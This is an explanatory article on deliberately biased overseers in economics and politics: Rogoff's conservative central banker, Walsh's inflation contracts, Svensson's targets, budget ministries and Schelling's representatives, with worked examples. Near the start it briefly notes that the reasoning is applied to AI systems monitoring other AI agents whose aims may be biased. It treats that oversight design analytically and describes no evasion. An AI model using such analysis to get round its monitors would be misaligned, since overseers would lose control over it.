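# Appointing a deliberately biased overseer to offset an agent's bias

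## What is a deliberately biased overseer, and why would anyone appoint one?

A deliberately biased overseer is someone who can restrain, correct or approve what another person does, and who was chosen because her aims differ from those of whoever appointed her. The best-known example is a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the society she serves does. Economists and political scientists have applied the idea to monetary policy, budgets and public agencies, and a few now apply similar reasoning to AI systems that monitor other AI systems.

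The arrangement has three parties, which can be illustrated with a government budget. The *principal* is the party whose interests count in judging the outcome, in this case the public. The *agent*, a spending department such as agriculture, acts with some freedom and has aims that differ from the principal's. The *overseer* is the finance ministry, which can trim or refuse the department's requests.

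Hallerberg and von Hagen (1999) argue in *Electoral Institutions, Cabinet Negotiations, and Budget Deficits in the European Union* that a department wants too much money because its minister's constituents pay only part of the bill. An agriculture minister, for example, cares about what farmers receive and what they pay in taxes. If farmers pay a tenth of all taxes, an extra euro of farm spending costs them ten cents, so she asks for more than she would if they paid the full amount. Every other minister reasons the same way, so total spending ends up higher than the cabinet would choose as a group.

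An agent's *bias* is the gap between what it wants and what the principal wants. In the simplest notation, the principal wants an action *a* to match some target θ and loses (*a* − θ)², while the agent loses (*a* − θ − *b*)², so *b* measures the bias. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) use this form for an AI agent whose *b* the designer may not know, and the weaker AI that monitors it may also be biased. A *skew* is a similar gap between the overseer and the principal, except that the principal chooses it. A *strict* overseer gives the agent's excess more weight, relative to the losses from restraint, than the principal does, and a *lenient* one gives it less.

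### The case for appointing an ally

The natural default is to appoint an overseer who wants what you want, which political scientists call the ally principle. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) states that, in a common result of the standard models of delegation, a principal choosing among candidates who differ only in their policy views picks the one with the closest views. The logic is hard to fault when the person appointed has full control, because any difference between her aims and the principal's then affects the outcome.

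Hallerberg and von Hagen's finance minister is an ally in this sense. They think his interests usually coincide with the general interest, partly because others judge him by the size of the deficit and partly because he has almost no budget of his own to defend. He makes the first budget proposal and limits how far the spending ministers can amend it. His power to do this ranges from 0 to 1. As it rises, the deficit falls towards the level that is best for the cabinet as a whole, and at 1 it reaches that level without the minister having to be biased.

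In a coalition, the finance minister may not be an ally of the other parties. He belongs to one party, and the others hesitate to give him strong powers because they fear he will steer money towards its voters. Hallerberg and von Hagen studied the fifteen European Union states between 1981 and 1994 and found that one-party governments tended to rely on a strong finance minister and coalitions on negotiated spending targets, which fits the ally principle. A difference in aims is not useful in itself, since a minister's bias towards his own party's voters does nothing to offset overspending.

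More direct tests of the principle are inconclusive. Researchers have no good measure of agencies' preferences, so most compare unified with divided government, assuming that a unified government can more easily appoint like-minded people. Jo's review of this work covers Epstein and O'Halloran, who found less delegation in the United States under divided government, and Volden, who found no such association in state welfare programmes between 1935 and 1996.

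### When sharing the principal's aims becomes a handicap

The argument for an ally assumes that the overseer simply picks the outcome. Often she can only respond to an agent who has thought about how she will respond, so her aims also determine what the agent expects to get away with.

In Jo's model, a civil servant drafts a policy, and the agency head can accept it or replace it, but replacing it takes time and effort. In an invented example, the legislature's favourite policy is at 0 on a line and the civil servant's is at 10. Everyone loses one point for each unit of distance between the final policy and their favourite, and the agency head loses another 3 points if she replaces the draft.

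Suppose first that the head's favourite policy is 0, the same as the legislature's. The civil servant drafts a policy at 3. Moving it back to 0 would gain the head 3 points, but she loses 3 points by overriding a draft, so she lets it stand, and the policy ends up 3 units from what the legislature wants. Now suppose that the head's favourite policy is −3. She would override a draft at 3, because she would gain 6 points and lose only 3. The highest draft she would let stand is 0, which is exactly what the legislature wants. A head at −5 would be too biased, because the highest draft she would let stand is −2.

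In this example, the right skew equals how far the civil servant can depart from the overseer's preference before overriding becomes worthwhile. More generally, Jo shows that when civil servants don't share a legislature's views, a legislature free to choose the agency head always picks someone whose views differ somewhat from its own.

A similar argument applies to budgets. In Swank's (2002) *Budgetary Devices for Spending Prone Ministers and Bureaucrats*, a minister who likes spending proposes a budget, and a prime minister can only accept or veto it. This makes spending too high. Swank compares a binding budget target with giving the veto to a finance minister who is averse to spending, and finds that the averse finance minister curbs spending more effectively. Hallerberg and von Hagen did not need the finance minister to be averse to spending because they considered one with complete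 control of the agenda.

### Discretion, commitment and the flood plain

An obvious objection is that the principal doesn't need a third party with odd preferences. If the problem is that the agent expects leniency, the principal could just announce that there will be none.

The answer depends on the difference between discretion and commitment. A decision-maker has *discretion* if she can choose the best action at the moment of acting, whatever she said earlier. She has *commitment* if she can fix an action or rule in advance and be believed. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that discretion can leave society worse off even when everyone agrees on the goal and the policymaker understands the effects of every policy.

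One of their examples is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody build houses. Once the houses exist, though, it is best to protect them with dams and levees, even at considerable cost. People can foresee this, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives a version with bail-outs instead of levees. After a flood, helping the victims is desirable, so a promise never to help is not very credible.

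Economists call such a plan *time-inconsistent*, meaning that it is the best plan when the government announces it but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott insist that this happens even when the policymaker weighs the whole future correctly. The plan fails because nothing makes the later policymaker consider how expectations of her choice affected what people did earlier.

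One solution is a law against building on the flood plain, which is the simplest form of commitment. Without such a law, a biased overseer can partly substitute for it. Suppose a house on the plain is worth 4 to its builder, floods will do 10 of damage to it without a levee, and a levee costs the public 6. With no house, everyone's payoff is 0. Society's total payoff is 4 − 6 = −2 with a house and a levee, and 4 − 10 = −6 with a house but no levee.

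An official who shares society's aims will build the levee if she finds a house there, because society then loses 2 instead of 6. The builder knows this and builds the house, so society loses 2. An official who counts every unit of public money double would refuse to build the levee, because to her it costs 12 and prevents only 10 of damage. The builder, expecting to lose 6 without the levee, doesn't build, and society stays at 0. Society is therefore better off, by its own measure, with the official who doesn't share its aims.

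She has done so without ever having to act on those values. A bias like hers deters people from choices they have not yet made, but it distorts the overseer's response to everything else. If a village had already stood on the plain before her appointment, she would let it flood, and society would bear 10 in damage to save 6 in public money.

### Sending someone else to play

The idea that a player can gain by handing a decision to someone with different preferences comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) discusses bargaining through a representative "with an incentive structure of his own". A motorist who threatens to sue over a dented car may not be believed, but the insurance company that takes over the claim has a reputation to protect in later accidents, so its threat is credible. His other examples include extortionists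 who hire sadists to collect.

He illustrates the point with a small game, which also introduces three terms needed for the rest of the subject. Row chooses top or bottom and Column chooses left or right. The last number in each cell is the payoff of a third person, a possible representative for Row.

| | Column chooses left | Column chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses top** | Row 5, Column 3, representative 2 | Row 0, Column 2, representative 1 |
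| **Row chooses bottom** | Row 0, Column 4, representative 1 | Row 1, Column 5, representative 0 |

A player's *reaction function* lists the player's best action for each action the other might take. Without the representative, Row's best reply to left is top (5 beats 0) and to right is bottom (1 beats 0), while Column's best reply to top is left and to bottom is right.

If the two players move simultaneously, the usual prediction is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of actions in which each is the best reply to the other. This game has two, top-left and bottom-right. Row prefers top-left and Column prefers bottom-right, and the payoffs don't determine which one they will reach.

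If one player moves first, the usual prediction is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. The leader uses the follower's reaction function to predict the reply to each action, then picks the action that leads to the best outcome for the leader. When Row leads, he chooses top, Column replies with left, and Row gets 5. When Column leads, he chooses right, Row's best reply is bottom, and Row gets 1.

Now suppose Column moves first, but Row has already handed his move irrevocably to the representative. The representative prefers top whatever Column does, since top yields the representative 2 rather than 1 if Column has chosen left, and 1 rather than 0 if Column has chosen right. Column foresees this and chooses left, which gives him 3, over right, which would give him only 2. Row then gets 5, instead of the 1 he would have got by playing for himself. Schelling adds that Row comes out ahead even if he has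 to fund the representative's payoff from his own, since 5 − 2 leaves him with 3.

The top-right cell is the important one. If Column chose right, Row would give in and get 1, and so would any representative who shared Row's preferences. The skewed representative would hold out, leaving Row with 0. Column believes the representative would do this, so he never chooses right.

The gain also depends on the order of moves. If Row moves first, Row gets 5 without a representative and doesn't need one. If the players move simultaneously, a representative still helps by removing the equilibrium that Row dislikes. How much an overseer's place in the order of moves changes how biased she should be is a separate question.

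### Three ways to skew an overseer

A principal who wants a biased overseer can change the weights in the overseer's objective, give her a different target, or pay her by results. The official on the flood plain had different weights, since she wanted what society wanted but counted public money double. Jo's agency head had a different target. Schelling's representative was closest to an overseer paid by results, because he could start with no stake in the game and acquire one through the payoffs Row assigned him.

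The three kinds of skew can be interchangeable over a narrow range of circumstances. Suppose revenue falls short and a finance minister must fill the gap with borrowing, service cuts, or some of each. The public's loss is the square of the borrowing plus the square of the cuts, so the public prefers to split any gap evenly. This example leaves out the agent to isolate the effect of the skew. Of three possible ministers, the first gives borrowing triple weight. The second gives it normal weight but aims for a surplus of 2, where the public aims for balance. The third has the public's objective but also loses 4 points for each unit borrowed and gains 4 for each unit of surplus.

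| Revenue gap | Borrowing the public wants | Triple weight on borrowing | Target of a surplus of 2 | Charge of 4 per unit borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

All three borrow the same amount at a gap of 4, but not at a gap of 8. The minister with the altered weight covers only a quarter of any gap by borrowing, while the public would cover half, so services vary more than the public would like. The minister with the altered target borrows 1 less than the public wants at every gap, but she still covers half of each additional unit by borrowing. The charge has the same effect as the altered target. If *x* is borrowing, *x*² + 4*x* equals (*x* + 2)² − 4, which is the loss of somebody aiming for a surplus of 2, minus a constant that doesn't affect any decision.

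*Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (Svensson, 1995) makes this comparison for central banks, where all three kinds of skew have been proposed. Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving inflation extra weight. Carl Walsh proposed, and Persson and Tabellini extended, a contract that penalises the bank in proportion to inflation. Svensson proposed a target below the inflation rate that society considers best. In the simplest case, he found that the right target matches the best contract and achieves what full commitment would, whereas extra weight on inflation makes output and unemployment more variable than they should be.

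That ranking depends on this year's unemployment not carrying over into next year's. If it does carry over, a constant target or a constant contract removes only the average excess of inflation. A target that varies with the state of the economy removes the rest of the excess but still leaves inflation too variable, so Svensson proposed giving that target to a central banker who also puts extra weight on inflation. A contract that varies with the economy would not need the extra weight, but Svensson thought targets were much easier to put into practice.

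## How does a conservative central banker offset the pull towards inflation?

Employers and workers usually agree wages in money terms for a year or more. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to the value of what it produces, so firms hire more people and output rises. A central bank can therefore use inflation to raise output, but only if the inflation is unexpected.

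Wage setters know this too, and Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, worked out what follows. A small version of their model needs two lines. Output, measured from its normal level, is

*y* = π − πe + ε

where π is inflation, πe is the inflation that wage setters expected, and ε is a supply shock, such as a bad harvest, which averages zero and has variance σ². Society loses

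π² + λ(*y* − *k*)²

so it would like zero inflation and output at *k* above normal, and λ is the weight it puts on output relative to inflation.

In Barro and Gordon's account, policymakers want more than normal output because the normal level is too low. Income tax and unemployment benefit discourage some work that would be worth doing, and Barro and Gordon assume the government has already done what it sensibly can about this through taxes and spending.

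Wage setters move first and build expected inflation, πe, into wages. The shock then arrives, and the banker, who has seen both the wages and the shock, chooses actual inflation, π. (Real central banks set interest rates, but little in the argument depends on that.) Society is the principal and the banker is the overseer. The wage setters are in roughly the same position as the builders on the flood plain, because they act on a forecast of what an official will do later. Unlike the builders, they gain nothing from a weak official and only want an accurate forecast. The problem arises because whoever chooses inflation after wages are set is tempted to raise it.

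### Why zero inflation is not believable

Take λ = 1 and *k* = 1, and leave out the shock for now. Suppose wage setters expect zero inflation. A banker who shares society's aims could keep inflation at zero, but output would then be 0 and society would bear a loss of 1 from the missed output. She chooses inflation of 0.5 instead, because that raises output to 0.5 and reduces the loss to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

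Wage setters can make the same calculation, so they won't expect zero. If they expect 0.5, her best choice is 0.75, and if they expect 0.75, it is 0.875. Their forecast matches her choice only when both equal 1. At that point, the harm from a little more inflation would exactly offset the benefit of the extra output, so she has no reason to surprise them.

Society ends up with inflation of 1 and output of 0. Its loss is 2, whereas zero inflation with the same output would give a loss of 1. Once wages have been set to allow for inflation of 1, the banker can't fix this by delivering zero inflation, because output would fall to −1 and the loss would rise to 4.

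Economists call the excess the *inflation bias*, and in general it equals λ*k*. The name is slightly awkward here because this banker wants exactly what society wants, so she isn't biased in the sense defined earlier. Her problem is time inconsistency, as in the levee example.

Barro and Gordon's own version uses unemployment to measure the economy and has the public and the policymaker choose at the same time. Inflation again settles above its best level and does not lower average unemployment. It is higher when normal unemployment is higher, when taxes and benefits discourage more work, and when people mind inflation less. So if economists are right that moderate inflation does little harm, a policymaker with discretion will produce a lot of it.

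Policymakers are tempted to create surprise inflation both to raise employment and to reduce the real value of money and government bonds. The loss in value works as a tax that holders discover too late to avoid. Barro and Gordon expected that linking bonds to the price level would lower inflation by removing the government's gain on them, unless it also made people mind inflation less.

They considered one remedy that needs no change of banker. Suppose wage setters expect zero inflation until they see a different rate, and from then on expect the full inflation bias. In the example, a banker who inflates gains 0.5 this year and loses 1 in every later year, so she keeps inflation at zero unless she values next year's losses at less than a third of this year's. The deterrent is weaker if wage setters forgive her after a while. The remedy also depends on wage setters treating one lapse as proof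 of future inflation, even though they learn nothing new from it about the banker or the economy.

### A banker who minds output less

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed instead that society appoint a central banker whose weight on output, λB, is lower than society's own λ, or equivalently one who puts extra weight on inflation. This "conservative" central banker is strict in the terms used here.

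She takes πe as given and minimises π² + λB(*y* − *k*)². Setting the derivative with respect to π to zero gives

π + λB(π − πe + ε − *k*) = 0, so π = λB(πe + *k* − ε)/(1 + λB).

Wage setters don't know the shock, which averages zero. Their forecast must therefore satisfy πe = λB(πe + *k*)/(1 + λB), which solves to

πe = λB*k*.

Putting this back into the two equations gives what actually happens:

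π = λB*k* − λBε/(1 + λB) and *y* = ε/(1 + λB).

Halving the banker's weight on output halves average inflation. Average output is zero whoever holds the job, but a lower weight makes output less stable. When a bad shock hits, society would like the banker to let inflation rise somewhat to protect output, and a strict banker lets it rise less. Half of each shock reaches output when λB = 1, two-thirds when λB = 0.5, and all of it when λB = 0.

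To find the best weight, put these outcomes into society's loss function, with society's own λ, and take the average over shocks:

expected loss = λ*k*² + λB²*k*² + σ²(λ + λB²)/(1 + λB)².

The term λ*k*² is the cost of the extra output society would like and never gets. Average inflation costs λB²*k*², and the rest is the cost of the swings in inflation and output that shocks cause. The loss is smallest where

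λB*k*² = σ²(λ − λB)/(1 + λB)³.

The left side measures the harm from the higher average inflation caused by putting slightly more weight on output. The right side measures the benefit from a better response to shocks. At λB = 0, the left side is zero and the right side is positive, so the banker should put some weight on output. At λB = λ, the left side is positive and the right side is zero, so society's own weight is too high. Between these values, the left side rises steadily and the right side falls, so they meet exactly once. As long as there are both a temptation to inflate and shocks to respond to, the best banker puts some weight on output, but less than society does.

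With λ = 1 and *k* = 1 as before, and σ² = 3.375, moving the banker's weight from 1 to 0.9 cuts society's loss from average inflation by 0.19 and adds less than 0.005 to its loss from shocks. The added loss is so small because a banker with society's own weight already responds to shocks in the best way, and small departures from a best choice hardly matter. Near the other end, moving the weight from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss from average inflation and cuts the loss from shocks by about 0.56. Rogoff used a general version of this reasoning, the envelope theorem, to show that the ideal banker gives inflation "a large, but finite, weight".

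In this example the best weight is 0.5, where both sides of the condition equal 0.5.

| Banker | Loss from missed output | Loss from average inflation | Loss from shocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society's own weight, λB = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6875 | 3.6875 |
| Best skew, λB = 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 3.125 |
| Minds only inflation, λB = 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.375 | 4.375 |
| Commitment | 1 | 0 | 1.6875 | 2.6875 |

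Commitment here means a promise, which people believe, to keep inflation at zero on average and to respond to shocks as society would want. Without commitment, society's loss is higher by 1, and appointing a central banker with the best skew recovers a little over half of that.

A banker who cares only about inflation can do worse than one with no skew. She delivers zero inflation every year, which removes the bias completely, but output then absorbs every shock in full. A law that always required zero inflation would do the same. With λ and *k* both at 1, this extreme is worse than no skew whenever σ² is above 2. Below that, it is an improvement, though still not the best option.

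How biased the banker should be depends on the country. The best weight would be 0.25 if σ² were about 0.65, and 0.75 if it were about 16. The banker should also be stricter when the temptation is stronger (a larger *k*).

### Charging for inflation or lowering the target

The strict banker is a compromise because λB determines both average inflation and the response to shocks. Society wants a low λB to keep average inflation down, but it wants λB equal to λ when responding to shocks. Two other ways of skewing the banker do not change λ.

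Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed a contract that ties the banker's rewards to inflation. Suppose she shares society's aims but also pays a charge *c* for each unit of inflation. She minimises π² + λ(*y* − *k*)² + *c*π, so her condition becomes

π + λ(π − πe + ε − *k*) + *c*/2 = 0.

Averaging over shocks gives πe = λ*k* − *c*/2. Average inflation is zero if *c* = 2λ*k*, which is 2 in the example. Inflation is then −λε/(1 + λ) and output is ε/(1 + λ), as under commitment. Society's loss is 2.6875.

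Svensson gets the same result with an inflation target. The banker minimises (π − π\*)² + λ(*y* − *k*)², where π\* is the inflation rate she aims for. Expected inflation is π\* + λ*k* and society wants zero, so the right target is −λ*k*, or −1 in the example. The banker still gives in to the usual temptation and overshoots her target by 1 on average, so average inflation is zero. The loss is again 2.6875, because a lower target and a constant charge have the same effect here, as they did for the finance minister.

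The bankers respond differently to a bad year, such as one in which ε = −1.5. That shock would cut output by 1.5 if inflation matched wage setters' expectations.

| Banker | Inflation with no shock | Inflation in the bad year | Output in the bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's own weight | 1 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| Half of society's weight on output | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Minds only inflation | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
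| Charge of 2 per unit, or target of −1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

A banker who gives output the same weight as society does raises inflation by 0.75 to protect output. With the charge or the lower target, she also raises it by 0.75, but starting from 0. A banker who gives output half that weight raises inflation by only 0.5.

The two skews change the cost of one more unit of inflation in different ways. The charge adds 2 to that cost whether inflation is low or high, so she chooses less inflation by the same amount every year, and the trade-off between a further rise in inflation and a further fall in output stays the same. Altering the weight changes that trade-off, so the distortion grows with the size of the shock. Persson and Tabellini (2024) explain in *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited* that deviations above and below cancel out under the contract because the charge is linear.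 In the example, the banker pays 1.5 in the bad year and receives 1.5 after an equally large good shock, so on average she pays nothing.

Rogoff's banker looks like the worst of the three on this evidence, but the model assumes that society can find a banker who shares its preferences exactly, knows how large the temptation is, and can write and enforce any terms it likes.

### Choosing the strict banker

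The advantage of appointing a strict banker is that society doesn't need to write anything down. It picks a person with known views and lets her act on them. It still has to judge how strict she should be, which depends on the size of future shocks. It also has to avoid overruling her once wages are set, when doing so would look attractive. The model also leaves out the government's budget, and Roettger (2017), in *Monetary Conservatism, Default Risk, and Political Frictions*, found that a strict central bank can lead a government to borrow more and default more often.

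The banker also shouldn't choose her own instructions. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, pointed out that, by Rogoff's argument, she too would do better by her own standards with someone stricter in charge. In the example, society with a weight of 1 wants a banker with 0.5. A banker with 0.5 would want a successor with about 0.30, who would want one with about 0.20, and so on. Walsh showed that a banker free to set her own performance measure ends up giving unemployment no weight, however much society cares about it. He thought this might help explain why central bankers were asking for mandates confined to inflation. In the example, such a mandate produces the loss of 4.375.

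### Writing the contract

The usual objection to Walsh's contract is that it only moves the problem, because a government that can't commit to low inflation has no obvious reason to stick to a contract that punishes inflation. Walsh replied that institutions are harder to change than policies. To back out of the contract, a government may have to amend a law, win a special majority or at least announce the change in public, while it can quietly allow more inflation this year without doing any of these. This makes the contract more durable than a promise, but no more durable than the institution that holds it.

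The size of the charge is another problem. It has to be large enough to matter to someone who is deciding a whole country's inflation rate, and Walsh accepted that incentives this strong may be hard to put into practice. He suggested that the government could instead fire the banker if inflation goes above a critical level. This threat is easier to believe than most, because a government with other candidates loses little by carrying it out, even if it is privately glad that she inflated.

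New Zealand came closest to this arrangement. Under a law that took effect in February 1990, the finance minister and the governor of the Reserve Bank signed a public agreement to keep inflation between 0 and 2%. The governor was free to choose how to meet the target and could be dismissed for missing it. The agreement allowed exceptions for events such as natural disasters, livestock disease, changes in indirect taxes and swings in world prices. These are all supply shocks, which in the model should be allowed to move inflation. Walsh thought the scheme matched the logic of the contract well, although the governor's pay was not tied to inflation.

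Persson and Tabellini don't think the charge has to be money. A banker may care more about her reputation, which a careful public review of her record can put at stake. Sweden's parliament commissions outside economists to evaluate the central bank, and the results are discussed in public hearings. In Britain the government sets the target, and the bank must explain any miss of more than one percentage point in an open letter. Persson and Tabellini argue that the target works better when the principal sets it than when the bank declares its own, which fits Walsh's worry about bankers who choose their own measures. It is much less clear that embarrassment rises in a straight line with inflation, as the model requires. If a large miss is disproportionately embarrassing, the banker will be too reluctant to let inflation move after a large shock, which brings back some of the distortion caused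 by Rogoff's conservative banker.

Walsh's contract also needs a banker who weighs output against inflation as society does. Suppose society offers the charge of 2 to a strict banker, who already has the weight of 0.5. The charge is larger than she needs, so average inflation is −0.5 and the loss is 3.125, the same as with no contract. A charge of 1 would bring average inflation to zero, but she would still respond too little to shocks, and the loss would be 2.875.

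### Announcing a target that the bank will miss

Svensson's version looks easier to run because governments already set inflation targets, but inflation would exceed the right target on average. If society's best inflation rate were 2% and the bias added one percentage point, the government would announce a 1% target and inflation would average 2%. Svensson acknowledged that inflation may exceed such targets on average and that people may not fully believe them, but thought they could still usefully reduce inflation.

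In the model, it does no harm that wage setters don't believe the banker will hit her target. When the target is −1, they correctly expect zero inflation. The scheme works because the banker feels each miss as a loss and so stops pushing inflation up sooner than she otherwise would. It is doubtful that a real committee would still feel this way about a target it had missed for ten years running, and a legislature that called the committee in to explain each miss would be demanding inflation of −1, which it didn't want.

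Targets also do less well than contracts when society is unsure of the banker's preferences. Beetsma and Jensen, in *Inflation Targets and Contracts with Uncertain Central Banker Preferences*, found that the best linear contract then does strictly better than the best target, and that combining the two does better still. *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, a Bank of England working paper, also favours the contract, because uncertain preferences make inflation much more variable under a target.

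The example suggests why. Suppose the banker turns out to care twice as much about inflation as society does, and wage setters know it. Under the target of −1, she cares twice as much about hitting −1, so average inflation is −0.5. Under the charge of 2, her stronger dislike of inflation pulls her towards zero, as society wants, and average inflation stays at zero. However, the contract's advantage depends on which of her preferences is uncertain. If she differs from society in her weight on output instead, as in the case of 0.5 above, the target of −1 and the charge of 2 both give average inflation of −0.5.

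### When the temptation varies

A constant penalty on inflation or a constant target offsets a constant temptation to inflate. But the temptation changes from year to year if wage setters learn something about the shock before they sign contracts. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, found that a banker who puts extra weight on inflation can then be worth having, even if the government can also use a contract with the banker, an inflation target and an employment target.

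The small model gives the same result if the shock has a part that wage setters foresee and a part that they don't. When they foresee a bad year, they expect the banker to want to inflate and build that inflation into wages, so it does nothing for output. A fixed charge can make this inflation average zero over good and bad years, but it can't reduce the swings. These are proportional to λB, so a lower λB makes them smaller. The condition for the best weight is the same as before, with the variance of the foreseen part in place of *k*² and the variance of the unforeseen part in place of σ². If those variances are 1 and 3.375, the best weight is again 0.5, even though the contract has already removed the average bias.

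In principle, a charge that varied with the foreseen shock would deal with this. Persson and Tabellini doubt that anyone could write one, because the normal level of output can only be estimated from economists' models, which give different answers. When the contract can't depend on that level, their best contract usually includes a penalty on the square of the distance from a target. A squared penalty is equivalent to extra weight on inflation, and it dampens the response to shocks that the banker ought to absorb. The case for Rogoff's banker therefore rests less on the average bias, which other devices remove with fewer side effects, than on a temptation to inflate that varies in ways that can't be written into a contract.

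### Whether there is still a pull to offset

All of this depends on *k* being above zero. If policymakers aim only for normal output, λ*k* is zero, and any skew does harm. Persson and Tabellini think this may be roughly true today. Estimates based on the 1960s and 1970s would imply a large bias, they say, but central banks and the public may since have learned that chasing more output backfires.

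They also note that the problem could return, and cite recent work by Rogoff among others. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues put a central bank that cannot commit into a standard modern model of the economy, in which firms have market power and adjust prices slowly. They found that a permanent increase in firms' market power, or in the distortions that discourage work, raises long-run inflation, which overshoots and then gradually declines. The loss compared with inflation targeting was large. This result is close to Barro and Gordon's claim that taxes and benefits feed inflation, so the argument doesn't depend on the details of their 1983 model.

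Discretion can also make inflation too low. When interest rates are already at zero and demand is weak, a central bank would like people to expect more inflation, because that makes borrowing cheaper in real terms. A banker with discretion takes expectations as given, so in normal times she ignores the help that slightly higher inflation would give in the next slump. Persson and Tabellini combined this effect with the ordinary bias towards inflation. Assuming a one-in-four chance that rates are stuck at zero and an ideal inflation rate of 2%, they calculated that inflation in normal times should average about 2.5%. They also found that the right penalty on inflation falls to zero when the ordinary bias is about 0.6 percentage points. If the bias is smaller, the banker needs a reward for inflation instead.

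## Does it matter whether the overseer acts before, alongside or after the agent?

Rogoff's central banker acts last, after wage setters have signed their contracts. Other overseers can choose when to act. A finance ministry can set its cuts before the spending departments send in their requests, decide on them while the departments prepare their requests, or wait for the requests and then trim them. The right bias is different in each case, and a bias that works perfectly in one order can be worse than having no overseer in another.

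The order depends on what each side can see when it decides, not on the date. The ministry acts alongside a department if neither knows the other's decision when making its own, even if one decides on Monday and the other on Friday. It acts last only if it sees the department's request and can still respond.

### A department and a ministry

An invented example shows how much the order can matter. A department, the agent, pushes its budget up by *p*. The finance ministry, the overseer, cuts it by *r*. The budget ends up *y* = *p* − *r* above the level that the public, the principal, would like. Their losses are:

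- public: *y*² + *r*²
- department: (*y* − 1)² + *p*²
- ministry: *y*² + *g*·*r*²

The public dislikes overspending, but it also dislikes the disruption that cuts cause. The department wants to spend one unit too much, and pushing for it takes effort. The ministry shares the public's aims except for the weight *g* it puts on disruption. It has no skew when *g* = 1, is strict when *g* is below 1, and is lenient when *g* is above 1. At *g* = 0 it is fully strict, meaning it minds only overspending.

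Without a ministry, the department minimises (*p* − 1)² + *p*², so it pushes by 0.5 and the public loses 0.25. A ministry is worth having only if it brings that loss below 0.25.

Setting the derivative of each side's loss to zero, with the other side's action held fixed, gives the two reaction functions:

- department: *p* = (1 + *r*)/2
- ministry: *r* = *p*/(1 + *g*)

The department pushes half a unit harder for every unit of the cut it expects. This table shows the public's loss for each order of moves.

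| Ministry's weight on disruption | Ministry acts first | Ministry acts alongside | Ministry acts last |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 0 (fully strict) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *g* = 0.5 (strict) | 0.222 | 0.313 | 0.05 |
| *g* = 1 (no skew) | 0.20 | 0.222 | 0.08 |
| *g* = 2 (lenient) | 0.210 | 0.20 | 0.118 |

### Before the agent: appoint an ally

Suppose the ministry announces a cut and can't change it later. It knows that the department will make up half of any cut by pushing harder, so overspending will be (1 − *r*)/2. It therefore minimises (1 − *r*)²/4 + *g*·*r*², which gives *r* = 1/(1 + 4*g*).

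With no skew, the ministry cuts 0.2, the department pushes by 0.6, and the public loses 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20. The public would have chosen the same cut in the ministry's place. Any other value of *g* moves the cut away from the best one, so the ally principle holds here without qualification. Skew can substitute for commitment, but a ministry that acts first can already commit.

A fully strict ministry cuts spending by 1. The department responds by pushing it up by 1, which cancels the cut. There is no overspending, but the public still bears the disruption of a large cut and loses 1, four times what it would lose with no ministry.

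### Alongside the agent: skew can only imitate leadership

If the ministry and the department decide at the same time, each has to act on a forecast of the other's decision. Both forecasts are right when the two reaction functions hold at once, which happens at *r* = 1/(1 + 2*g*).

With no skew, the ministry now cuts a third of a unit, the department pushes by two-thirds, and the public loses 0.222. The ministry cuts too much because it takes the push as given and assumes that each extra unit of cuts lowers spending by one unit. But the department has already added half a unit to its request for each unit of cuts it expects, so the ministry overestimates what cutting achieves. A ministry that minds disruption more than the public does cuts less, which offsets this error. At *g* = 2 it cuts 0.2, the same as an unskewed ministry that acts first, and the public again loses 0.20.

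When the ministry moves first, the department's push will be (1 + *r*)/2 whatever the ministry's aims, so changing *g* only changes which point on that line the ministry picks. A ministry that shares the public's aims already picks the best point, so no other value of *g* can do better. A strict ministry picks a worse point, and once *g* falls below 0.75, the public would be better off with no ministry.

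Economists worked out the same logic for competing firms in the 1980s. The owner of a firm corresponds to the principal, her manager to the overseer, and the rival firm to the agent whose behaviour she wants to change. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987), each owner pays her manager on a mix of profit and sales revenue. A manager paid partly on sales acts as if production cost less than it does, so he produces more.

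Suppose that two firms sell the same product, and that the price exceeds the cost of making a unit by 12 minus their total output. If both managers maximise profit and choose output at the same time, each firm produces 4 and earns 16. Firm 1 would earn 18 if it produced 6 and firm 2 cut back to its best reply, 3. But firm 2 has no reason to believe that firm 1 will produce 6, because a profit-maximising manager at firm 1 would produce only 4.5 even if firm 2 did produce 3.

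A manager who behaves as if each unit cost 3 less would actually produce 6. Firm 2's manager knows how firm 1 pays its manager, so he or she produces 3. The skew earns firm 1 exactly what it would have earned by producing first, an equivalence Vickers established in 1985. Scrimitore (2010) found in *Managerial Incentives and Stackelberg Equilibria in Oligopoly* that this equivalence holds for any number of profit-maximising rivals, but only if a single firm skews its manager.

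| | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same time, no skew | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Firm 1 first, no skew | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Same time, only firm 1 skews | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Same time, both skew | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.52 | 11.52 |

The last row is Fershtman and Judd's main case. Each owner tries to lead the other's manager, and because both do, both earn less profit than if neither had tried, though their customers gain.

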